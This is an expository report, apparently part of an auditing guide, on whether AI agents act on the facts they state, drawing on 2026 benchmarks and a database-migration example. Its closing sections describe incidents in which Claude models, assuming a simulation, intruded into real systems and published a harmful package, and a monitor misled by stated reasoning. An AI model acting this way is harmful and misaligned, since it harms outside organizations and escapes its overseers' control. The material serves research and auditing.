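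Accuracy depends on the length of a sequence as well as on familiarity. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), leading models from early 2026 played whole games of chess without a list of legal moves, and their illegal and badly formatted moves were concentrated late in the games. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave six models explicit rules for changing a grid of about 250 cells and asked for the final grid after a series of changes. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got the grid exactly right 95% of the time after one change and 13% of the time after 64.

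A fall like this can happen even when the model has the rules right. If it slipped at random on 5% of changes and never recovered, it would be right only about 4% of the time after 64 changes. Asking the model several times about the first wrong step on its own helps to tell a random slip from a wrong rule.

None of these studies of general models used an opponent that searched for mistakes, so their figures may understate how often a determined tester could make the models fail. Balogh and Jelasity's strongest attack requires the probability of every illegal reply, which companies that sell access to a model often don't provide. An auditor can estimate these probabilities by asking the same question many times, but this is slow for rare errors.

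### Searching for the stale backup

The migration domain is small enough to compare random testing with an exhaustive search. From the usual start, the true rules allow 42 different sequences of four actions. Only one of them, `stop_writes`, `take_backup`, `resume_writes`, `stop_writes`, leads to a point where the mistaken rules wrongly allow `migrate`, and no shorter sequence does. A tester who picks a legal action at random at each step has a 1 in 48 chance of producing it. After 100 random sequences, the tester still has a 12% chance of having missed the mistake, whereas trying all 42 is certain to find it.

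Larger domains have too many sequences to try, and looking one move ahead may not be enough. A model that follows the mistaken rules perfectly would show no error until the last `stop_writes`, so nothing would lead the chess opponent's method to choose the first three actions. The search has to look several steps ahead, or start from a suspected mistake and have a planner find a distinguishing query, as the Agent Interrogation Algorithm does. An auditor should report the failure rate from ordinary jobs separately from the rate under search. The rate from ordinary jobs estimates how often the company's usual plans will fail, while the rate under search helps show what could happen when the schedule changes or someone deliberately tries to cause a failure.

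All of these tests require the true rules, to keep the test sequences legal and to score the answers. A company that has the rules can check every plan against them, so it would find the tests most useful for choosing between models. A company without them could test a model on a similar domain that has written rules, but the chess results show how much worse a model can do in unfamiliar situations.

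The same-state test requires the least knowledge, because someone only has to confirm that two histories leave the systems in the same condition. For example, a database administrator can confirm that, for a migration, a stale backup is no better than never having taken one. The auditor can then ask the model whether `migrate` is possible after each history. If the answers differ, the model has made a mistake.

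## Do models act on the assumptions they state?

A language model may correctly answer that reopening the shop makes the backup out of date, and then plan a midnight migration without taking a new backup. To find out how often this happens, an auditor has to ask the model what is true and what it would do in the same situation, and compare the answers.

### Facts and actions in the same situation

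Suppose the team took a backup at five, the shop was open from six to eleven, and writes have now stopped again for the migration. The auditor describes this to the model in two separate conversations, asking in one whether the backup is current and in the other what to do next. The correct answers are "no" and `take_backup`.

| Is the backup current? | Next action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| no | `take_backup` | both right |
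| no | `migrate` | fact right, action wrong |
| yes | `take_backup` | fact wrong, action right |
| yes | `migrate` | both wrong |

A model that answers "yes" and then migrates makes the stale-backup mistake and acts on it. One that answers "no" and migrates anyway states the correct fact but doesn't act on it. A model that answers "yes" and still takes a new backup may simply do so before every migration. As with consistency probes, the conversations have to be separate so that one answer can't influence the other.

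Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, made this comparison in 19,663 situations. Most came from text games about household chores, cooking and moving around a grid; others came from customer service and coding. Each description included the goal, what had happened so far and every possible action. The factual questions included whether the last action had succeeded, what the agent was holding and whether the rules permitted a given action. Programs worked out the correct answers from the simulators and databases.

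Fourteen of the eighteen systems they tested are "System One" models, which pick from a supplied list in a single pass without writing any reasoning. Developers use them in agents because they are fast and cheap. Three others are ordinary open-weight language models with reasoning switched off. The last, GPT-6.1, reasons before it answers and served as a comparison. The table shows four of the eighteen.

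| System | Both right | Facts right, action wrong | A fact wrong, action right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV (System One) | 66.0% | 17.3% | 10.4% | 6.4% |
| Eikos-27B (System One) | 69.1% | 15.9% | 10.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B (reasoning off) | 73.5% | 15.3% | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-6.1 | 84.4% | 9.9% | 4.0% | 1.7% |

For the six most accurate systems (GPT-6.1 and five of the fast ones), 73–85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly, with GPT-6.1 at 85%. When these systems got at least one fact wrong, they still chose the right action 62–70% of the time.

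These figures understate how closely wrong actions are linked to wrong factual answers. GPT-6.1 answered every factual question correctly in 94% of situations, so about 94% of its wrong actions would have come in those situations even if its answers were unrelated to its actions. It chose a wrong action 30% of the time when it had a fact wrong, nearly three times the 10.5% rate when it had them all right. Better systems also tend to have a higher share of wrong actions with correct facts, partly because they get fewer facts wrong.

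Li and colleagues searched the games exhaustively and found that many of the actions they had marked as errors were just as good as the expected ones. This was true of 34% of the errors GPT-6.1 made when its facts were correct in the household game, 64% in the grid game and 96% in the cooking game. In customer service, most of its errors came from replying to the customer or checking a record again when the reference solution made the change. A company might well prefer that behavior in a system that can change its records.

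But the errors weren't random either. In 141 situations, all 14 of the reasonably accurate fast systems had every fact right and still chose a wrong action. If each system's errors had fallen at random among similar situations, we would expect no such cases. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 40% of the 141. Something about these situations makes them hard. The right action may have depended on something the questions didn't cover.

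### When correct answers determine the action

Before blaming a model for ignoring what it knows, an auditor should check that the questions cover what the decision requires. Li and colleagues give a test for this that doesn't involve the model at all. Take a group *S* of situations with the same goal and rules in which all the factual questions have the same correct answers, and let *G*(*s*) be the set of correct next actions in situation *s*. The questions are sufficient for this group if at least one action is correct in every situation in it:

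⋂ *G*(*s*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *s* in *S*.

Suppose the auditor asks whether writes have stopped and whether a backup exists, but not whether the backup is current. The goal is to switch to the new schema, and the old one is still in place.

| Writes stopped? | Backup exists? | Backup current? (not asked) | Correct next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | no | `stop_writes` |
| no | yes | yes | `stop_writes` |
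| yes | yes | no | `take_backup` |
| yes | yes | yes | `migrate` |

The two questions are sufficient while writes are running, because `stop_writes` is correct whatever the state of the backup, but they are not sufficient once writes have stopped. The last two rows have the same answers to both questions, yet no action is correct in both. A model could correctly answer "yes" to both questions and then migrate with a stale backup. The auditor would record that the model had the facts right and acted wrongly, even though it may have acted on the assumption that the backup was current. Adding a question about whether the backup is current separates the two rows, and the questions then pass the test.

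The auditor has to check the whole group of situations at once. If the correct actions are *a* or *b* in one situation, *b* or *c* in another, and *a* or *c* in a third, every pair of situations shares a correct action, but no action is correct in all three. A program can check every group in a small domain, but failing to find a counterexample in a collection of real cases doesn't prove that the questions are sufficient. The test also requires someone who knows the correct actions. A company without written rules can still ask its database administrator to think of two situations that would produce the same answers but call for different actions.

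### Failing to put the facts together

The questions in the main comparison were not designed to be sufficient, so Li and colleagues also generated 1,200 situations with questions that were. Each situation had four rules in order of priority, a default action if no rule applied, and a history that settled eight facts, only four of which mattered to the rules.

JEV answered the questions about the relevant facts almost perfectly. It also chose the right action every time when given a list of the facts without the history, but only 79% of the time when it had to work from the history. Adding the four relevant facts to the history raised this to 97%, while adding four irrelevant ones lowered it to 75%. Adding JEV's own earlier answers also raised it to 97%, and a program that applied the rules to those answers did better still. About half of JEV's 251 errors came from skipping a rule that applied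 and using a later one that also applied. Most of the others came from acting on a true fact that the rules didn't mention.

These results are good evidence that a model can have the right information and fail to use it, but they don't hold for every model. Gemma-4-31B chose correctly 99% of the time from the history alone. GPT-6.1 chose correctly 93% of the time. When the questions were sufficient, it had all four relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors, so most of its errors came with a misread fact, almost the reverse of the 85% figure.

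In the original situations, adding the correct answers to the factual questions helped much less, raising accuracy by 3 to 7 points for most of the fast systems and by about 1 point for GPT-6.1. If unused facts had been the main problem, a reminder should have fixed more errors. In the household game, telling JEV its next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or heating it, raised its accuracy by 16 points, while no list of facts alone raised it by more than 6. JEV mostly had trouble choosing the next sub-goal or pursuing it. In 37% of its errors in this game, it had all the facts right and named the correct sub-goal when asked separately, but chose an action that didn't serve that sub-goal.

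### Changing a fact and watching the action

A counterfactual probe can test both a model's factual answers and its actions. In the customer-service situations, Li and colleagues changed one field in a record so that the company's policy required a different action. JEV, Gemma and two other systems answered every question about all 374 edited situations correctly. But in the 83 cases with a matched original, these four systems changed their action only 22–57% of the time. The best system, Eikos-27B, changed it 72% of the time. A model that behaves this way would correctly report that the backup is out of date but still propose the same migration.

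The same systems handled changes to the rules much better. When told that a cooking game's rules differed from the usual ones, most of them followed the new rules at least 90% of the time. An auditor should therefore test changed facts and changed rules separately.

In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) tests whether a model's action changes when the decisive piece of information changes and stays the same when only irrelevant details do. The test doesn't ask the model what it believes. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, removing the decisive information from the prompt reduced correct actions from 99.8% to 3.7%, so its choices depended on that information. In a smaller test with GPT-5.4-mini, the decisive information practically named the action to take. When Jia replaced it with information from a different case, the model followed the replacement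 96% of the time. An agent that keeps notes could make the same mistake if it relied on a note saying "backup current" from last week's migration.

### Measuring the gap in expected value

The four outcomes treat a belief as either right or wrong and count a trivial slip the same as a disaster. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, instead measure how much an agent loses by its own lights. Let *q*(*s*) be the probability that the agent gives to state *s*, *T*(*s*, *a*) the state that follows action *a*, and *g* the value that the agent places on a state. The belief-action gap of action *a* is

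*R* = max over *a*′ of E[*g*(*T*(*s*, *a*′))] − E[*g*(*T*(*s*, *a*))],

where E is the average over the states, weighted by *q*. The gap is zero if the agent's action is the best one given what it believes.

With the earlier figures for failed migrations, migrating with a stale backup loses 20 hours on average (1/20 × 400). Suppose a new backup takes one hour of work. If an agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the backup is stale, it should expect to lose 14 hours by migrating at once and one hour by taking a new backup first. If it migrates at once anyway, the gap is 13 hours. If the agent thinks the chance is 2%, it should expect to lose 0.4 hours by migrating at once, so that is the better choice. Migrating at once then leaves a gap of zero, even if the backup is stale, because the mistake is in the agent's belief.

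Okcu and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text. The model had to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal, and it could see the whole grid at every step. The researchers estimated its beliefs with classifiers trained on its internal activations, and inferred its values from its moves using inverse reinforcement learning. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The estimated beliefs became less precise after reasoning. In states that the classifiers hadn't trained on, they located the agent exactly 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards.

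Reasoning brought the model's moves closer to the best moves given its estimated beliefs, without making those beliefs more certain. But the estimates are rough. The inferred values predicted only 45% of the model's moves after reasoning and 29% before, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Less certain beliefs can also shrink the gap between moves and beliefs on their own, because they make the actions look more alike. The formula is useful for thinking about an audit, but these numbers are a weak basis for comparing models.

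The researchers also asked the model directly about its surroundings. In three cases where it had walked into a wall, it correctly answered that there was a wall in that direction. The researchers selected these cases from the model's failures, so they show that this can happen but not how often. The researchers also warn that a separate question may bring out information the model didn't use when it chose its move.

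Models also state assumptions in their written reasoning, and the grid experiment tested how well that reasoning matches the choice of action. The researchers interrupted the model at many points and made it choose a move. Its choice typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. Where the text stated a clear decision, it did so about 500 tokens later. In the decisions the researchers examined closely, the preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of the model's answers about its surroundings changed from right to wrong or the reverse in only 14 of those cases. The reasoning also influenced the choice. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched every time if it had given its eventual move less than a 70% chance, and 62.5% of the time if it had given that move at least a 95% chance.

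### A correct diagnosis and a bad order

In longer tasks, an agent also has to decide how strongly to respond to a problem. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), four models managed the stock of an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. Each model had to infer problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, from imperfect signs in a weekly report. It also had to write down its reasons with every order, and another language model checked which problems those reasons named.

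A score of 0 means the model's costs matched those of a simple ordering rule that ignores the signs. A score of 1 means the model's costs matched those of a program that uses the same signs to calculate the probability of each problem. The last column covers the simulations with long-lasting port congestion and shows how often the company ran out of stock in a week when the model had correctly named a current problem.

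| Model | Hidden problems named | Score | Ran out of stock despite correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 43% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 40% |

The models detected problems about equally well, but their costs differed greatly. Two did worse than the rule that doesn't use any of the signs. When a canal closed for two weeks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro bought air freight, a four-week price lock and far more stock than it needed, and it was still paying for these purchases after the canal reopened.

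The shortages are weaker evidence of a failure to act. All four models ran out of stock more often in the bad weeks they had diagnosed than in those they had missed (34% against 19% for Claude Sonnet 5), because severe problems are easier to notice and more likely to cause shortages. A shortage may also result from an order placed weeks earlier.

One of Claude Sonnet 5's failures suggests a different explanation. The model had been out of stock for two weeks and correctly reported that the port was congested, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were already on their way. Those units were stuck behind the congested port. Although Deb and Krishnan treat this as a failure to act on a correct diagnosis, the order followed from the model's statement that goods in transit would cover the shortage. The grader only checked whether the model had named the problem, which isn't enough to determine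 an order. The reference program also had the exact probabilities of each problem starting and ending, while the models had only a description in words, so part of the difference in cost may come from missing knowledge.

### Acting correctly after a wrong answer

A model can also act better than its answers suggest. A false-belief task requires keeping track of what another person wrongly believes, such as that an object is still in the room where they last saw it. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) built two versions of each task. In one, the model read a story and answered questions about what the characters believed. In the other, it had to bring about the same beliefs by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. The table, calculated from the paper's counts for 440 false-belief tasks, shows how often the stronger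 models succeeded at acting.

| Model | After answering every question correctly | After at least one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 38% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 73% |

GPT-5's answers were weak evidence of whether it would succeed. It answered a question wrongly for 102 tasks, but it could do 74 of them. Slater and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that newer models may be better at tasks presented as actions because developers increasingly train them to act as agents.

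The two versions are less closely matched than Li and colleagues' situations. The story shows one way to reach the goal, and a model acting for itself may find a simpler one that doesn't depend on the fact it got wrong. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. Even so, a wrong answer in an interview is a reason to watch the model plan, but it isn't enough to rule the model out.

### Predicting behavior from explanations

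A stated assumption might be useful to an auditor if it helps predict the model's next plan, whether or not it produced the current one. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, called this property counterfactual simulatability. If a model's explanation for why eagles can fly is that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The explanation has this property if the model does give that answer, even though penguins can't fly.

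Each explanation gets two scores, precision and generality. Both use only the changed questions for which the explanation implies an answer. Precision is the share of these questions where the reader's prediction matches the model's actual answer. Generality is one minus the average similarity between pairs of these questions, so an explanation scores higher if it covers more varied cases.

Suppose a model takes a second backup and says it did so because the shop had reopened since the first. The auditor writes ten variations of the shop's schedule, and the explanation implies what the model should do in eight of them. If the model's plans match the explanation in six of those eight, precision is 75%. If the eight schedules differ only in closing time, generality is low. Even perfect precision would then not show what the model does when staff enter phone orders while the shop is closed.

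On yes/no questions about general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4, where guessing would give about 50%. GPT-4 once explained that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because pork is uncommon there, and then said that pork belly is not hard to find there. People's ratings of how logical and factually correct an explanation was barely correlated with its precision, so an auditor can't pick out the useful explanations by how convincing they sound.

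Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a question and GPT-4's answer, with or without an explanation, and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to a changed version of the question. The volunteers predicted correctly 61.4% of the time without an explanation and 63.4% with one, a gain of about 14 correct predictions in 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Such explanations may be worse for an auditor than none, because they made people much more confident but hardly more accurate.

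Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also decided the changed question, but not when the change involved a condition they never mentioned. Some persuasive details led people to abandon correct predictions. Language models given the same prediction task gained more, about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. These models could decline to predict, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3, so the results may not hold for current models. An auditor can run the same experiment on a current model by predicting its plans for changed schedules before seeing them.

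### Why answers and actions come apart

A model might say that the backup is out of date and then migrate the database anyway for several reasons. The statement may be unfaithful, meaning that the model produced it to answer the question and it plays no part in the plan. The model may have the information but fail to use it when it plans. Or the questions may have missed something the plan depends on, such as an assumption that the company keeps a second, live copy of the database.

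The auditor can try to separate these by repeating the request for a plan with the model's own answer added. If the model now takes a new backup, it probably had the information but wasn't using it. JEV's gain from 79% to 97% is a result of this kind. If the model still migrates without a new backup, the auditor can ask why that is safe. If the model mentions a live copy, the auditor had failed to ask about one, and can test whether it matters by stating that there is no such copy. If the model agrees that there is no copy, that the backup is stale and that migrating requires a current one, but migrates anyway, its statements are of little use for predicting its plans. The cause could still be a failure to combine the facts rather than an unfaithful statement, and behavior alone may not show which.

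The evidence that models fail to use information they have is strongest for fast models that write no reasoning, because Li and colleagues tested them on a task where the questions were known to cover everything the right action depended on. Most of GPT-6.1's errors in that test came from misreading facts. The stock-keeping experiment tested current models on a more realistic task, but its questions left out too much to show that the models failed to use information they had. Claims that a model "knows better" are therefore somewhat doubtful unless someone has checked what the right action depends on.

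Acting against a stated belief can also be reasonable. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents playing Werewolf, a hidden-role game, a running estimate of who was probably a werewolf. The agents' actions matched the estimate only about 21% of the time, yet the villagers' side won 39% of games with it and 20.5% without it. The researchers can't explain the improvement. They note that an agent may depart from the estimate by mistake, because of something another player said, or to mislead its opponents. An auditor should therefore look at individual mismatches before counting them as failures.

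The paired test is practical for a company without a written domain model, because the database administrator only has to supply the correct facts and the correct next action for each situation. But even if a model passes 30 out of 30 varied tests, its true mismatch rate in similar situations could still be almost 10% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The auditor should therefore use most of the tests for schedules where the backup goes stale.

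## When a usual assumption is false

In the paired tests, the auditor tells the model that the shop was open all evening. On a real job, the model might have to find this out without being told. A planted-exception test measures whether it does. The auditor builds a task in which something normally true is false, leaves signs that the model can find, and records what the model does.

### Building the task

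Suppose the shop is closed on Sundays, so a backup from Saturday night is still current when the team migrates on Sunday evening. One Sunday the shop opens for a sale. The auditor recreates that Sunday on a test copy of the company's systems, with Saturday's backup in place and 40 new orders in the order log, and asks the model to migrate the database. The request doesn't mention the sale. The auditor then records four things:

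- whether the model checks, for instance by looking up the time of the latest order
- whether it notices, which its reasoning or reply may reveal by mentioning orders newer than the backup
- whether it tells the team
- whether it changes its plan and takes a new backup.

A model may take a new backup before every migration without looking at the orders, or it may see Sunday's orders and migrate anyway, so its actions don't reliably show what it noticed. The auditor therefore also needs a control, which is the same task without the sale. If a model takes a second backup in both versions, it has a safe habit, but the test hasn't shown that it noticed anything. A model that refuses to migrate in both versions isn't useful to the company.

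The exception should be a fact about the environment, such as whether orders came in on Sunday. If the right action depends on the user's tastes, people will disagree about what it is, and a "failure" may only mean that the model misjudged a preference.

The signs also have to be within the model's reach. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, prove a limit on what any agent can do without them. Let *p*₀ be the probability that an agent acts before asking the user anything in the normal version, and *p*₁ the same probability in the version with the exception. Then

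|*p*₁ − *p*₀| ≤ *d*,

where *d* is the total-variation distance between the agent's possible observations in the two versions, meaning the largest difference in probability that the versions give to any set of observations. If every lookup returns the same result in both versions, *d* is zero, and even the most careful agent acts equally often in both. Such a test measures the tools more than the agent.

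### Do models look?

Zhao and colleagues studied the usual assumption that a description fits only one record. For example, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but there are two reservations under that name. The agent can search, open a record and cancel a reservation, but it can't undo a cancellation. The researchers wrote 16 tasks of this kind and varied how much the search reveals. The table shows how often the agents went ahead without asking. The newest models, tested in October 2026, were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

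| What the search returns | 36 earlier models | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two; the tool's description mentions the limit | 84% | 38–81% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

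The earlier models mostly stopped when they could see both records, but often went ahead when they saw only a count. Most could report the count correctly when asked separately. They usually failed because they didn't open the second record. Agents that opened it rarely went ahead, while those that didn't went ahead in about three-quarters of runs. That comparison alone doesn't prove that opening the record stopped them, since the agents chose whether to open it. But when the researchers raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high, it opened the second record in over 90% of runs, up from under 10%, and went ahead in under 5%. It still went ahead nearly every time when only one record matched.

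When a count revealed more than one record, the newest models opened all of them and then never acted. When nothing in the search result or the tool's description indicated a second record, they acted about as often as when there was only one. For the Sunday sale, this suggests that a current model would probably react if the backup report included the time of the latest order. Whether the model would open the order log unprompted is much less clear.

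Agents sometimes check an assumption more carefully if the user states it. In a second set of tasks, a user asks the agent to delete a folder and adds "It is empty", although a count shows one item. The 27 earlier models that reliably acted when such a claim was true went ahead despite the item in 28% of runs with the false claim and 67% of runs without any claim. But adding "There is only one" to the requests about duplicate records raised the rate of going ahead from 65% to 78% for the 18 models in that comparison. A team that writes "Saturday's backup is current" in its request could therefore make the agent more or less careful, so the auditor should test the task with and without that sentence.

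The researchers also tried this in an existing test of customer-service agents by adding a second customer with the same name and zip code. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier models changed that customer's records or used their payment method in about a quarter of conversations. Two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. Much of the fault lies with the lookup tool, because it gave no sign that there was a second customer.

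### Do they mention what they find?

A model that notices a problem can still leave it out of its report. Chen and Arifuzzaman's *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* scores noticing and reporting separately. In its benchmark, DiscRun-Bench, agents prepare real data sets that contain traps, such as mixed units or a manual that doesn't match the file. One file lists all the S&P 500 companies for each date in a single cell, where most files would use separate columns. An agent that reads only the first name in each cell produces a normal-looking table that tracks only one company. Programs check the values in the output, and keyword searches check whether the agent's report mentions the trap.

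The tasks use ten data sets and have 33 variants, some with a hint about a trap and some without. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned 57% of the traps without a hint and 76% of those with one. A closed question such as "Does the manual match the file?" also contains a hint, so an auditor who asks it is likely to overestimate how often the model would have noticed the problem by itself.

When Chen and Arifuzzaman had Haiku write a plan before starting and check its work afterward, its rate for traps without hints rose to 74%. So Haiku could recognize many of the traps it had previously not mentioned. The same routine did not help two weaker models.

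Haiku and the larger Sonnet 4.6 missed only 1 of 38 traps involving units, but 36 of 37 in which the documentation didn't match the data. Apparently they usually assumed that the documentation was right. An auditor could test for this assumption by giving the model the company's migration instructions with one step out of date.

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests agents when a different assumption is false, that their tools work. The agents act as a car's voice assistant, with 58 tools for functions such as navigation and climate control. In 90 tasks, the researchers removed a tool, one of its settings or the data it returns, so the agent could not do what the driver wanted and had to say so. In another 50 tasks, the request was ambiguous, and the agent had to work out the meaning from stored information or, if that failed, ask the driver. Some of these ambiguous requests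 depend on the driver's preferences, so the missing tools are the better example of a planted exception. Each model tried every task three times.

| Model and task | Succeeded at least once | Succeeded all three times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, something missing | 82% | 60% |
| GPT-5, ambiguous request | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, something missing | 71% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ambiguous request | 68% | 46% |

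GPT-5 handled nearly a third of the ambiguous requests correctly in some attempts and wrongly in others, so one successful run is weak evidence that a model will notice the exception next time. In about 90% of the failures on ambiguous requests that the researchers analyzed, it acted or asked a question before gathering the available information. In about 70% of the analyzed failures where something was missing, it didn't say so. For instance, it didn't mention that it couldn't run a weather check that the rules required.

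### When every step succeeds

A missing tool produces an error or an empty result, but when a backup is stale, every step of the migration still succeeds. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) calls this a latent failure and tests for it in a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. If an agent cuts raw chicken on a board and then uses the unwashed board for salad, no action fails, but the salad is contaminated. The program that runs the plans tracks such hidden changes and checks the state of the kitchen at the end.

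Six models wrote plans for 100 recipes. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, produced 17 plans without any error, and between 29% and 56% of each model's plans contained a latent failure. The models reused dirty boards, left ovens on, and skipped precautions that recipes seldom mention, such as washing dirty eggs. (US food-safety advice is not to wash eggs from a shop, so a cook might dispute some of these rules.)

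Letting GPT-5.4 see the result of every action reduced its ordinary errors from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98 because the extra steps it took to recover from errors created more opportunities for contamination. Asking it to predict each action's consequences and check for hazards before choosing the action reduced latent failures to 0.34, even without feedback. Most of the SIMMER results come from plans that models wrote without observing the kitchen. These results show that models overlook unstated conditions, but they don't show whether a model would have found a sign of such a condition if there had been one.

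*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests agents in scenarios that do contain signs that a usual assumption may be false. In one example, a user asks a phone assistant to delete old documents to free up space, and the assistant is expected to check first whether the files have a backup. In the 56 scenarios about irreversible actions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, met every requirement half the time. A common failure was acting on what the agent saw at the start without looking further. The benchmark includes only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and another passed, so its scores are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often agents delete files carelessly in ordinary use.

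### A real network taken for a simulation

In 2026, Anthropic encountered a false assumption that nobody had introduced on purpose. In several security tests, it had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. While looking for text hidden for the exercise, the models broke into real organizations' systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) attributes the models' conduct largely to a false belief. The models' written reasoning supported this explanation. Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, would be wrong if the registry were real. It then decided that the registry was simulated and published the package, which 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic considered the incidents "closer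 to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the model in a test).

In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation and concluded instead that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based solely on their statements.

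In one test, Anthropic showed each tool output from the run to a separate instance of Mythos 5 that hadn't seen the rest of the run. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly identified evidence as real only three times, which Anthropic reports as 1% of all actions. (The run had about 1,880 actions, so the percentage presumably refers to a subset.) It had treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and hadn't addressed whether it was real in 27%.

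The comparison is slightly uneven because the investigators asked the separate instances whether each output looked real, but nobody asked Mythos 5 this during the run. When Mythos 5 did take a position then, it called the evidence simulated more than 60 times as often as it called it real. The comparison is fairer for a second model, an internal research model, because it covers a period when that model was trying to work out whether the internet was real. That model judged 31% of the evidence real, while a separate instance judged 66% of it real.

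Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5's actions depended on its stated belief by editing the record of the run and letting the model continue from there. The edits added signs of a real system, such as genuine security certificates, at the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. The share of replays in which it wrote that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by that route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish instead.

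If Mythos 5 had continued only because it thought the system was simulated, evidence against that belief should have made it continue less often. But the evidence may only have made it less sure, and it might still have stopped if convinced the system was real, which fits its response to the explicit statement. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. Either way, the stated belief did not reliably predict how the model would act as the evidence changed. The stated belief also misled a monitor based on another Claude model, which flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions with access to the reasoning but about 50% without it.

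Claude Opus 4.7 acted on a different assumption. When the investigators paused its run and asked whether its target was a real company, it said yes 89% of the time. But 75% of the time it also said that it had permission to access the system. The investigators edited the record of the run in several ways to see which assumption affected its behavior.

| Change to the record | Replays in which it went on using the real system |
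|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Registration details of a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23%, nearly all only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

An auditor who asked only whether the company was real would have recorded a correct answer and missed the assumption that mattered, which was that the model had permission. That assumption was easy to challenge, because whenever the investigators asked who had given permission, the model answered that it had none.

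In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured when the research model stopped by itself after recognizing a real company. But when the investigators later replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the one good run was weak evidence, as it had been with the car assistant.

### Why an interview can miss the assumption at work

Much like a model in an interview, the separate instances of Mythos 5 saw one piece of evidence, had no task to finish, and had no earlier actions they might need to justify. Their answers were mostly right, but a reader could not have predicted from them how the same model would interpret the same evidence many hours into a task.

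Some of the difference comes from the pressure to finish. When the investigators reminded Mythos 5, just before its next action, which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped in 90% of replays. When three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the action, it stopped in 40%. When the research model's instructions let it end a broken task without penalty, it gave up the task every time, within four turns of finding that its target was gone. An audit should therefore include long tasks and tasks that the model can't complete, both with and without a permitted way to stop. In the migration example, the auditor could make the backup tool fail on Sunday evening and see whether the model postpones the migration or goes ahead, relying on Saturday's backup.

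A model may also recognize an audit. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews evidence that leading models can distinguish records of tests from records of real use with accuracy well above chance. The evidence is mixed on how much this changes their behavior. Models often behave more safely when they mention being tested, but adding or removing such remarks changed some open-weight models' answers little or not at all.

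Anthropic's attempt to recreate the incidents shows that recognizing a test can also make behavior worse. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 simulated runs. In 76% of those harmful runs, it reasoned as if the whole environment were simulated, and in the rest it assumed that the infrastructure was real but the other parties were bots or actors. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions in 31% and 33% of runs, and only when they stated that the environment was a simulation. This time the environment really was a simulation, so the results don't show what the models would do on a real network.

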